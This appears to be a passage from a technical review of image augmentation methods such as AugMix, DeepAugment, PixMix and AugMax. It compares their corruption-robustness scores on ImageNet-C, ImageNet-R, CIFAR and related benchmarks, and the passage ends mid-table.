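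Later work on adversarial mixing has concentrated on Mixup-style methods. AdAutoMix trains a second network to produce mixtures that are hard for the classifier. *S²-FracMix* uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to compare it with AutoMix, which also learns how to mix, but not adversarially. The last column gives the error under FGSM, an attack that changes each pixel in a single step.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C (%) | FGSM error (%) |
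|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.45 | 46.66 | 88.24 |
| PuzzleMix | 79.96 | 51.04 | 80.52 |
| AutoMix | 80.02 | 50.75 | 82.67 |
| AdAutoMix | 81.55 | 51.44 | 75.66 |

Compared with AutoMix, AdAutoMix gains 1.5 points on clean images and lowers the error under attack by seven points, but it gains only 0.7 points on corrupted images. Its accuracy on corrupted images, 51.44%, is about 14 points below the main AugMax result with a ResNet-18. The training set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that varied distortions of a single image prepare a classifier for corruptions better than hard mixtures of two images. *InstructMixup* adds that both AutoMix and AdAutoMix require a lot of computation and work poorly with Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

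Worst-case training can also act on the loss instead of the mixture. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* adds a term to the loss of Mixup, Manifold Mixup (which blends the network's internal signals) and NoisyMix. The term trains the network against the worst collection of images within a set distance of the training data. In six comparisons on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose in four and fell in two, and it never changed by more than 1.5 points. The calibration of the classifier's confidence improved in all six.

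Most other successors to AugMix have widened the range of distortions. In its review of that work, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists methods that mix the style, spatial layout or frequencies of images, and methods that combine several augmentations through ensembles of networks. It does not mention a search for adversarial mixing weights.

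## Comparing corruption scores with AugMix plus DeepAugment

PixMix and AugMax both beat AugMix in their own papers, but AugMix combined with DeepAugment is a stronger competitor on ImageNet-C. More than a year before PixMix or AugMax appeared, that combination had lowered a ResNet-50's mCE to 53.6, well below PixMix's 65.8. The two scores come from papers with different baselines, so subtracting one from the other does not reliably measure the gap between the methods.

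### How DeepAugment distorts an image

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment. AugMix alters the image directly, whereas DeepAugment passes it through an image-to-image network and alters the network's calculations. It uses two existing networks: EDSR, which enlarges pictures and fills in detail, and CAE, which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it.

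For each network, the procedure is:

1. Load the trained weights and apply a random selection of distortions to them, such as setting weights to zero, reversing their sign or transposing them.
2. Pass a training image through the network. At several layers, distort the signal too, for example by flipping it, reversing its sign in random places or applying an extra activation function.
3. Save the output as a new training image with the original label.
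4. Before the next image, draw new weight distortions with a probability of 5%. Otherwise keep the current ones.

One set of distorted weights therefore serves 20 images on average, while the signal distortions change with every image.

A toy example shows why the object stays recognizable. Suppose a network rebuilds a pixel by adding 0.5 from a channel for broad brightness and 0.1 from a channel for fine detail. Zeroing the detail channel gives 0.5 instead of 0.6, which softens the picture. Reversing its sign gives 0.4, which swaps the light and dark sides of small edges. Both changes leave the broad shapes intact. Real networks have many layers, so the distortions interact and produce textures and colour shifts that no short list of operations contains.

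Running ImageNet through both networks yields two distorted copies of the training set. The classifier trains on these and the clean images together, about 3.8 million images instead of 1.28 million. It sees the same two distorted versions of each photograph in every epoch, whereas AugMix makes new versions each time. Hendrycks and colleagues prepared the copies in advance because EDSR and CAE had to process one image at a time, since a whole batch sent through one distorted network would receive the same distortion.

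With a ResNet-50, the EDSR copy alone lowered mCE from 76.7 to 64.0, the CAE copy alone lowered it to 67.0, and both together reached 60.4. EDSR helped most with pixelation, where it reduced the corruption error from 77 to 46. CAE did not help with JPEG compression (78 with it, 77 without), although it is a compression network.

### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

AugMix's score on a ResNet-50 is 65.3 in the DeepAugment paper, 68.4 in its own paper and 71.0 in the PixMix paper. PixMix's 65.8 is better than the last two but worse than the first. The AugMix scores differ for two main reasons.

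First, the papers do not measure mCE in quite the same way. Four classifiers appear in both the DeepAugment and PixMix papers, each with the same clean error in both. One was trained on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks (style transfer), and another on images with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor.

| Training | Clean error in both papers | mCE, DeepAugment paper | mCE, PixMix paper | Gain over standard, DeepAugment paper | Gain over standard, PixMix paper |
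|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 76.7 | 78.2 | – | – |
| Style transfer | 25.4 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR copy only | 23.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Four clean errors match, so these are probably the same trained networks. If so, the difference in mCE comes from testing, for example from how each team prepared the corrupted images. The gains over standard training agree to within 0.1 points for two of the methods but differ by 2.9 points for speckle noise. Comparing gains therefore removes most, but not all, of the difference between papers.

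The second reason is the JSD loss, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix in the PixMix comparisons because of its memory cost. That is a reasonable choice for a reader with a fixed memory budget. It does mean that the AugMix in those tables is a weaker method than the one its inventors recommend, and the difference on ImageNet-C is large:

| Paper | Training | Baseline mCE | mCE | Gain | Clean error |
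|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | AugMix | 80.6 | 68.4 | 12.2 | 22.4 |
| PixMix | AugMix without JSD loss | 78.2 | 71.0 | 7.2 | 22.8 |
| PixMix | PixMix | 78.2 | 65.8 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| DeepAugment | AugMix | 76.7 | 65.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 |
| DeepAugment | DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| DeepAugment | DeepAugment and AugMix | 76.7 | 53.6 | 23.1 | 24.2 |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix gains 11 to 12 points with the JSD loss and 7 without it. PixMix's 5.2-point lead over AugMix therefore shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.0 points when both methods run as designed, which makes them about equally good. If the JSD loss helped the AugMix classifiers in the PixMix paper as much as it did in the AugMix ablation, PixMix's leads of 2.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.9 on CIFAR-100-C would each fall to about one point.

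DeepAugment with AugMix lowers mCE by 23.1 points, nearly twice as much as PixMix. Relative to their baselines, the reductions are 30% for the combination and 16% for PixMix. The combination also helps on a larger network, ResNeXt-101, where it lowered mCE from 66.7 to 44.5. Pretraining the same network on about a billion Instagram images reached 51.7.

The PixMix paper does not include this combination among its baselines, although Hendrycks is the first author of both papers. Its appendix includes only the EDSR half, in a table kept separate for noise-based methods because they sometimes "nearly overlap with the test distribution". This half alone has an mCE of 65.4, slightly better than PixMix's 65.8.

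### Where each method gains

The average gains over standard training within each family of corruptions show how differently the methods work. Gains in the first two columns are relative to the PixMix paper's baseline, and those in the other three are relative to the DeepAugment paper's.

| Family | AugMix without JSD loss | PixMix | AugMix | DeepAugment | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
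| Noise | 9.7 | 27.3 | 14.7 | 33.0 | 36.7 |
| Blur | 6.3 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 24.3 |
| Weather | 6.5 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| Digital | 7.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 21.8 |

PixMix gains 27 points on noise and about 4 on blur. Its errors on glass blur (88) and zoom blur (77) are almost as high as those of standard training (90 and 80). AugMix without the JSD loss does better on blur, so PixMix is a poor choice for a camera that often produces out-of-focus or shaky pictures. PixMix's best results relative to AugMix plus DeepAugment are on weather, where the two nearly match.

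These figures also cast doubt on the decision to put EDSR in a separate table. The EDSR copy alone gains 26 points on noise and PixMix gains 27, so if strong gains on noise are a reason to separate a method, that applies to PixMix too.

DeepAugment and AugMix work well together because they help with different corruptions. DeepAugment is much better on noise (an average error of 49 against 67) and on pixelation (48 against 60), while AugMix is better on motion blur and zoom blur. The combination has a lower error than either method alone on 14 of the 15 corruptions. On brightness, its error is one point higher than DeepAugment's. The combination's total gain of 23.1 points is more than four fifths of the sum of the two methods' separate gains.

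The combination also has a lower error than PixMix on all 15 corruptions. The difference ranges from 4 points on snow, fog and brightness to 26 on pixelation and 27 on motion blur. When each method is compared with its own paper's baseline, the combination gains more on 14 corruptions and PixMix gains more on brightness (6 points against 5). Based on its code, PixMix's training operations seem to include a change of brightness, which would explain the exception.

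In the PixMix paper's per-corruption results, the CutMix row is identical to the baseline row for all 15 corruptions. The values average 78.3, which is closer to the baseline's mCE of 78.2 than to CutMix's 77.8, so the CutMix row is probably a copying mistake and the baseline row is safe to use.

### What the better corruption score costs on clean images

On the ImageNet validation set, PixMix has a clean error of 22.6%, and DeepAugment with AugMix has 24.2%. Standard training gives 23.9% in both papers, so PixMix improves on it by 1.3 points, while DeepAugment with AugMix is 0.3 points worse.

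Which matters more depends on how many corrupted pictures the classifier will meet. A rough calculation needs the difference in mCE as a difference in ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues report both for a ResNet-18. Between standard training and DeepAugment with AugMix, mCE fell by 18.2 points and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 14.9, or about 0.8 points of accuracy for each point of mCE. The combination's gain in mCE is 10.7 points larger than PixMix's, which would then be worth about 9 points of accuracy on corrupted images. If a share $q$ of all pictures is corrupted, the combination makes fewer mistakes overall when

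$$9q > 1.6\,(1 - q),$$

which means $q$ above about 15%. This assumes that the corrupted pictures are as bad as an average ImageNet-C picture. If they are milder, the share has to be higher. A photo archive with a few blurry pictures would therefore do better with PixMix, and an outdoor camera that works through rain and darkness would probably do better with the combination.

Neither paper tests PixMix on top of DeepAugment. DeepAugment's distorted copies are ordinary image files, so a team could apply PixMix to them as easily as AugMix. But PixMix and DeepAugment both help most on noise, so their gains may overlap more than those of AugMix and DeepAugment.

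### AugMax on ImageNet-C

Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for their ImageNet experiments, which rules out a direct comparison with the ResNet-50 scores above. Their results are percentages, apart from mCE:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.83 | 30.91 | 87.47 |
| AugMix | 68.06 | 34.58 | 83.08 |
| AugMax with DuBIN | 67.62 | 35.01 | 82.56 |
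| DeepAugment and AugMix | 65.32 | 45.84 | 69.29 |
| DeepAugment and AugMax with DuBIN | 64.43 | 46.55 | 68.47 |

The 0.71% lead on ImageNet-C in the AugMax paper's abstract is the difference in accuracy on corrupted images between the last two rows (46.55 minus 45.84), so it applies only when AugMax and AugMix are both combined with DeepAugment. Without DeepAugment, AugMax leads AugMix by 0.43 points. The abstract's other three leads, on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, are over plain AugMix. Treating all four as the same kind of comparison overstates AugMax's lead on ImageNet-C by more than half.

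AugMax also scores 0.44 points below AugMix on clean images, which cancels its 0.43-point gain on corrupted ones if a deployment sees equal numbers of each. With DeepAugment, it gains 0.71 points on corrupted images and loses 0.89 on clean ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than 55% of images are corrupted. Wang and colleagues don't report how much ImageNet results vary between training runs. In their repeated CIFAR runs, the standard deviations ranged from 0.03 to 0.62 points, so differences this small could easily be chance.

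DeepAugment matters far more than the choice between AugMix and AugMax. Adding it to AugMix raises accuracy on ImageNet-C by 11.3 points, over 25 times the gain from AugMax. It also lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points on this small network, a larger drop than on a ResNet-50.

The experiment may not show AugMax at its best. Its lead over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C was 0.87 points with a ResNet-18 and 3.03 with a ResNeXt-29, the largest of the three networks in that test. The 3.49 points given in the abstract for CIFAR-100-C also come from the ResNeXt-29. Training time may matter too, since Wang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix for 180. With the smaller network and shorter training, AugMix lowered mCE by only 4.4 points, compared with 12.2 in its own paper, and reduced clean accuracy instead of improving it. A ResNet-50 trained for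 180 epochs would be a fairer test of AugMax, but the AugMax paper does not include one.

On Tiny ImageNet-C, also with a ResNet-18, AugMax was 1.82 points more accurate than plain AugMix, but only 0.32 points more accurate when both used DeepAugment. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases, so the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet does not occur on every dataset.

### When the augmentation resembles the test

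Mintun, Kirillov and Xie argued in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that a good ImageNet-C score can partly reflect resemblance between the training augmentations and the test corruptions. They represented image changes as points in a trained network's feature space and measured the distance from each corruption to the closest of many sampled augmentations. They used the closest one because a classifier can learn to handle a corruption from a fairly small number of similar examples. Error on a corruption tended to be lower when a similar augmentation was available. They then built ImageNet-C̄ to expose such resemblance, and recent augmentations were clearly less effective on it.

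PixMix does very well on this test. Its error on ImageNet-C̄ is 44.3%, compared with 61.0% for standard training and 56.5% for AugMix without the JSD loss. The individual corruptions show where the gain comes from:

| Corruption in ImageNet-C̄ | Standard | AugMix without JSD loss | PixMix | Gain from PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric sine waves | 86 | 83 | 48 | 38 |
| Single-frequency pattern | 80 | 76 | 47 | 33 |
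| Plasma noise | 77 | 71 | 48 | 29 |
| Blue noise | 62 | 51 | 40 | 22 |
| Inverse sparkles | 78 | 75 | 65 | 13 |
| Brown noise | 45 | 42 | 34 | 11 |
| Checkerboard | 55 | 48 | 48 | 7 |
| Sparkles | 38 | 36 | 33 | 5 |
| Perlin noise | 41 | 38 | 37 | 4 |
| Refraction | 48 | 45 | 44 | 4 |

The first three rows account for 60% of the total gain, and all three corruptions lay a regular or cloud-like pattern over the photograph. PixMix adds similar patterns during training. The stripes in its feature visualizations resemble a single-frequency pattern, and programs commonly draw plasma noise with a fractal method. Mintun and colleagues' warning therefore applies to PixMix on the benchmark they designed to avoid the problem. They released the benchmark ten months before PixMix and designed it to address resemblance to ImageNet-C, so it could not guard against a method that mixes in patterns.

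The overlap does not explain all of PixMix's gain. On the last six rows, where the resemblance is weaker, PixMix's average error is 43.5%, against 50.8% for standard training and 47.3% for AugMix. Its gain over standard training there is 7.3 points, about twice AugMix's 3.5. That is probably a better guide to how much PixMix helps with an unfamiliar corruption than the headline gain of 16.7 points. MoireDB would have an even closer overlap because its ring patterns are themselves concentric cosine waves, so its users should leave the first row out of any comparison on ImageNet-C̄.

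Neither paper gives results for DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-C̄. The PixMix paper includes only the EDSR half of DeepAugment, which has an error of 54.7%. That is a gain of 6.3 points, well behind PixMix's, even though the two methods have nearly the same mCE on ImageNet-C. AugMix without the JSD loss gains 4.5 points, so the pair would gain 10.8 if the gains added up fully. The CAE copy and the JSD loss would add something more, but PixMix could well have the lower error on this test. The combination's large lead on ImageNet-C may therefore also depend partly on which corruptions the benchmark contains.

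### Higher scores without new training images

Later work started from DeepAugment and AugMix and lowered ImageNet-C scores further by changing how classifiers are trained or tested. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) averaged the predictions of two ResNet-50 networks. One specializes in corruptions of fine detail, such as noise and blur, and the other in broad changes, such as fog and contrast.

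To make the fine-detail specialist, they added a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring values in the network's first layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}\Big(|F_{c,i,j+1} - F_{c,i,j}| + |F_{c,i+1,j} - F_{c,i,j}|\Big),$$

where $F_{c,i,j}$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\lambda$ is $10^{-5}$. The penalty discourages filters that respond erratically to single noisy pixels. Used alone, it lowers error on fine-detail corruptions but raises clean error, which is why they pair the specialist with a second network.

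The pair reached an mCE of 47.9 with a clean error of 22.7%, almost the same as PixMix's clean error. Two ordinary networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 51.9 and 24.0%, so the specialization helps beyond the usual benefit of averaging. To get this score, however, Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned the specialists on Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and contrast changes. Gaussian noise and contrast are among the 15 test corruptions, and Gaussian blur is close to the defocus blur in the test. Without this fine-tuning, the pair had an mCE of 49.7 and a clean error of 23.6%, which makes for a fairer comparison with the other methods. Both versions need two networks for every prediction.

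Their second experiment needs no retraining. The means and standard deviations that batch normalization keeps from training no longer fit when the pictures are corrupted. Recomputing them on unlabelled corrupted images lowered the mCE of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2, a larger improvement than PixMix's. The same step lowered the mCE of DeepAugment with AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4 and that of the specialist pair from 47.9 to 41.2. It works only if the user can collect enough pictures with the same kind of corruption before making predictions, such as a long run of frames from one foggy camera. When single pictures arrive with unrelated defects, the model still needs robustness from training.

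### Corruption scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on small images has moved well past both AugMix and its combination with DeepAugment. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained a Wide ResNet on a mixture of real images and images from a diffusion model. They repainted some of both in the style of paintings and then applied TrivialAugment, which makes one random simple change to each image. The figures are accuracies in percent, so higher is better:

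| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C̄ | Tiny ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.55 | 48.11 | 46.66 | 24.67 | 31.03 |
| AugMix | 86.57 | 62.97 | 58.31 | 36.13 | 33.98 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 88.72 | 63.36 | 57.30 | 36.29 | 38.06 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 91.71 | 71.16 | 61.25 | 40.33 | 38.89 |
| NoisyMix | 92.35 | 72.36 | – | 40.85 | – |
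| Synthetic images, style transfer and TrivialAugment | 91.35 | 71.14 | 61.61 | 49.26 | 44.72 |
| The same with random erasing and two kinds of noise | 92.28 | 73.04 | 62.56 | 49.24 | 44.68 |

DeepAugment adds only 0.4 points to AugMix on CIFAR-100-C and 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet-C. Its large advantage on ImageNet does not carry over to small images, perhaps because its networks distort detail that a 32-pixel picture hardly contains. PixMix looks stronger in this setting, with 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C. That is 19.5 points above its own baseline, while AugMix with DeepAugment gains 15.3 points over the baseline in the table. The comparison is only approximate because PixMix used a larger Wide ResNet.

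With 600 epochs of training, the best versions of the new method reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 90.5% and 69.5% for PixMix and 92.11% and 68.86% for AugMax at its best. On Tiny ImageNet-C, Siedel and colleagues report 50.86% in their abstract but 50.15% in their results table. Without DeepAugment, AugMax's best accuracy on that dataset was 38.67%.

Two features of these experiments make the progress look larger than it is. First, TrivialAugment draws on the same operations as AutoAugment, including the brightness and contrast changes that AugMix leaves out. The last row of the table leads AugMix by 10.1 points on CIFAR-100-C but by only 4.3 points on CIFAR-100-C̄, which is the pattern that Mintun and colleagues warned about. Second, the synthetic pictures for Tiny ImageNet came from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the larger collection from which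 Tiny ImageNet is drawn. Adding them raised clean accuracy from 61.95% to 73.37% even without other augmentation, so part of the gain on corrupted images probably reflects extra information about the classes.

The fourth row may be the most useful for someone choosing a method for small images. The method there combines TrivialAugment with patches of noise and random erasing, which blanks out rectangles, and it needs neither a mixing set nor an adversarial search. It beats AugMix with DeepAugment by 7.8 points on CIFAR-100-C and by 4.0 on CIFAR-100-C̄, and it matches the far more elaborate synthetic-image method to within half a point on both.

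The 27.8% error on CIFAR-100-C claimed for *S²-FracMix* in 2026 would put it level with NoisyMix, but it still needs to be independently reproduced.

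## Checking robustness beyond synthetic corruptions and ResNets

A good score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-C̄ shows that a classifier can handle images corrupted by a program. Images in real use also differ from the training photographs in other ways, such as being drawings, blurred by camera shake or taken in another country. For the DeepAugment paper, Hendrycks and colleagues collected four test sets of such images, partly to check an earlier claim that augmentation does not significantly help with natural changes. Augmentation helped on two of the four.

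### Paintings, cartoons and toys

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Most come from Flickr searches for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", and people then checked them in two rounds. Renditions are new to a classifier trained on ImageNet because ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

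Errors on ImageNet-R are easier to compare across papers than mCE. The DeepAugment and PixMix papers give identical errors for four networks, and their errors for standard training differ by only 0.1 points. One table can therefore hold the ResNet-50 results from both:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Clean error on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 23.9 |
| AugMix without JSD loss | 61.7 | 22.8 |
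| PixMix | 60.1 | 22.6 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 22.5 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 25.4 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 23.3 |
| Noise2Net | 57.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 24.2 |

PixMix lowers the error from 63.8%, the baseline in its own paper, to 60.1%. It beats that paper's version of AugMix, which leaves out the JSD loss, but AugMix with the JSD loss has an error 1.2 points lower than PixMix.

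Hendrycks and colleagues write in the PixMix paper that PixMix outperforms every method except style transfer on renditions. Style transfer has an advantage on this test because its training images look like artworks. But the claim covers only the paper's main comparison, and Noise2Net, which the paper lists separately among noise-based methods, has a lower error than both PixMix and style transfer.

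Noise2Net is a variant of DeepAugment that needs no trained image-to-image network. It passes each training image through a few blocks of the form

$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon f(x),$$

where $f$ is a small convolutional network with random weights and $\varepsilon$ is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. The program draws new weights for every batch of images, so the distortions keep changing throughout training. Its clean error is almost the same as PixMix's, and its error on renditions is 2.5 points lower. PixMix is the better of the two on ImageNet-C.

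Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gives by far the lowest error. The 10.7-point gain is close to the sum of the separate gains (6.1 and 5.0), so the two methods seem to help with different pictures here too. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as support for the texture bias hypothesis, which holds that convolutional networks rely too much on surface texture and too little on shape. A cartoon dog keeps a dog's shape but loses the texture of its fur, and augmentations that distort texture would teach a network to depend less on texture. A larger network also helps. ResNet-152 has 58.7% error, about the same as a ResNet-50 with AugMix.

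Papers sometimes report the gap between the error on renditions and the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes, but this gap can be misleading. Adversarial training has a gap of 43.5 points, smaller than the 45.2 of DeepAugment with AugMix, because it raises the error on ordinary photographs from 7.9% to 25.1%. Its error on renditions, 68.6%, is higher than that of standard training.

### Photographs with real blur

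ImageNet-C's blur comes from a formula. To find out whether it stands in for real blur, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". They compared the errors of ResNet-50 classifiers on these photographs with their average errors on the four synthetic blurs:

| Training | Error on synthetic blur (%) | Error on real blurry photographs (%) |
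|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Style transfer | 61 | 56.7 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million labelled images. The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, which supports using synthetic blur to choose between them, but synthetic blur is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. DeepAugment with AugMix gains 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur, and the other two augmentations in the lower rows also gain less than half as much on real blur as on synthetic blur. The 0.2-point difference between AugMix and DeepAugment amounts to two of the 1,000 photographs.

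The PixMix paper has no results on these photographs. PixMix barely improves on standard training for synthetic blur, so a large gain on real blur would be surprising.

### Storefronts and clothing

The other two test sets change the circumstances in which somebody took the picture. StreetView StoreFronts contains shopfronts cut out of Google StreetView images, and the classifier has to recognize one of 20 types of business, such as a bakery or a pharmacy. The training set has 200,000 images from the United States, Mexico and Canada, all from 2019 and from a newer camera system. Each of four test sets changes one of these conditions. The table gives errors in percent for a ResNet-50:

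| Test images | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment | Style transfer | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 29.9 | 28.5 |
| Older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| Taken in 2017 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 29.2 |
| Taken in 2018 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 29.5 |
| Taken in France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 57.4 |

DeepAugment makes the classifier worse on every test set, by 2.4 to 3.3 points. AugMix is the only method that helps, and it gains at most 1.3 points. Changing the camera or the year barely affects even the standard classifier, so augmentation has little room to improve it. Testing on storefronts in France doubles the error, and no augmentation reduces it much. Hendrycks and colleagues point to differences in architecture and storefront design, which rotating, posterizing or blurring images of Canadian storefronts does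 not reproduce.

The researchers do not explain why DeepAugment hurts even under the training conditions. It may be because recognizing the type of a business often depends on lettering and other small details, which DeepAugment's networks distort. If so, the same could happen with any task that depends on fine detail, and PixMix would carry a similar risk. The results are also difficult to check, because the researchers could keep each version of the data for only 30 days. They did not test DeepAugment combined with AugMix on this data.

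DeepFashion Remixed contains photographs of clothing. The 48,000 training images show garments at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Eight test sets each change one of these conditions. Because a picture can contain several garments, the score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the classifier ranks the garments that are present above those that are not, up to a maximum of 100.

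| Training | mAP, same conditions | mAP, average of eight changed conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6 | 55.1 | 22.5 |
| Random erasing | 78.9 | 56.4 | 22.5 |
| DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 23.4 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 22.9 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 80.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 |

The augmentations raise the score under changed conditions by 1.2 to 2.2 points. They raise it at least as much under the training conditions, so the classifier is better overall but no more robust. One exception is garments that nobody is wearing, where AugMix raises mAP from 50.5 to 57.3, although pretraining on ImageNet-21K reaches 63.0. Small garments score 39.4 with or without AugMix.

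### Difficult and newly collected photographs

Results are similar on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that common classifiers get wrong. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 2.2% of them correctly. DeepAugment with AugMix raises that to 3.9%, and pretraining on ImageNet-21K raises it to 11.4%. The baseline is very low partly because the collectors chose pictures that are hard for a ResNet-50.

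Wang and colleagues tested AugMax on CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected counterpart of the CIFAR-10 test set. All three networks are ResNeXt-29 models:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Accuracy under spatial attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.60 | 88.90 | 30.30 |
| AugMix | 96.25 | 88.90 | 54.30 |
| AugMax with DuBIN | 96.39 | 90.64 | 63.20 |

AugMix does not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, although it makes the same network over 17 points more accurate on corrupted images. AugMax improves accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 1.74 points, which is about 35 of the roughly 2,000 images. Wang and colleagues do not report how much this result varies between training runs. The gain is encouraging but needs to be repeated on a larger set of photographs. They did not test AugMax on ImageNet-R, so it is missing from the table of renditions above.

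### Attacks that move the picture

The last column of that table shows robustness to spatial attacks, which shift or rotate the picture rather than change its pixel values. Wang and colleagues use a "worst-of-10" attack, which tries ten random transformations of each test image and keeps the one with the highest loss.

This test is severe even for a fairly stable classifier. If a classifier recognizes an object in 90% of its shifted and rotated versions, the chance that it classifies ten independent draws all correctly is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. The standard network's 30.30% accuracy therefore does not mean that it misclassifies a typical small rotation 70% of the time.

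AugMix adds 24 points and AugMax another 8.9. Both methods train on rotated and translated images, so the attack uses changes that the networks saw in training. The result is useful when the camera may be crooked or objects may be off-centre. It is weaker evidence of robustness to changes that are absent from the training operations, and it does not carry over to attacks on individual pixels.

### What PixMix's adversarial score means

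PixMix's adversarial score is the error under the 20-step attack, which may shift each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-100, this error is 96.8% with standard training, 95.6% with AugMix and 92.9% with PixMix. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 91.3%, 86.8% and 82.1%.

Out of 100 CIFAR-100 test images, the standard classifier gets 79 right before the attack and 3 after it, while the one trained with PixMix gets 80 right before and 7 after. Out of 100 CIFAR-10 images, both get about 96 right before the attack, but after it the standard classifier gets 9 right and the PixMix classifier gets 18. PixMix roughly doubles the number of correct answers under attack, but its classifier still misclassifies more than nine in ten of the CIFAR-100 images it had recognized before.

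On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues found that every method they tested fell to zero accuracy under the same attack, so they left the results out of their tables. PixMix beats other augmentations on adversarial robustness, but several of those reduce it. Cutout, for example, raises the CIFAR-100 error under attack to 98.5%. A network trained with PixMix is still not adversarially robust, so it is unsuitable where an attacker can alter the images. A larger change per pixel would lower its accuracy further.

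The PixMix paper's summary table gives the CIFAR-100 baseline as 96.5%, but its two fuller tables give 96.8%. The stated improvement of 3.9 points fits only 96.8%, so 96.5% is probably a misprint.

Anyone who needs protection against pixel attacks has to consider adversarial training, which greatly increases error on clean images. In the DeepAugment paper, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean error of 46.2% on ImageNet, compared with 23.9% for standard training. The AugMax paper reports no results for AugMax under pixel attacks. AugMax also searches for the worst case during training, but only among mixtures of ordinary image operations, so there is no strong reason to expect it to protect against changes to individual pixels.

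### Vision transformers

The papers that introduced PixMix, AugMax and DeepAugment tested only convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, and there is little direct evidence on how the three methods work with them.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, noted a lack of work linking augmentation strategies to the robustness of vision transformers. They studied other augmentations, but their baseline is what the three methods would have to improve on. DeiT-S, a transformer about the same size as a ResNet-50, has an mCE of 54.6 and a clean error of 20.2% with ordinary training. A ResNet-50 needs both DeepAugment and AugMix to reach a similar mCE, and its clean error is then four points higher.

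Part of that advantage comes from the training recipe rather than the architecture, since DeiT's recipe already includes Mixup, CutMix and AutoAugment. Transformers also differ in robustness. Swin-T is more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images (81.2% against 79.8%), yet its mCE is 62.0. When Tian and colleagues let neighbouring patches overlap and added a convolution to each block, Swin-T's mCE fell to 54.1. DeiT-S improved by only 2.4 points with similar changes.

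They then tried two augmentations developed for convolutional networks. One of them, which recombines the frequency components of images, brought no gain on transformers. The other, adversarial noise training (ANT), uses a small network that learns to shape random noise so that it fools the classifier. The table gives results for DeiT-S:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | The same without noise corruptions (%) | mCE |
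|---|---|---|---|---|
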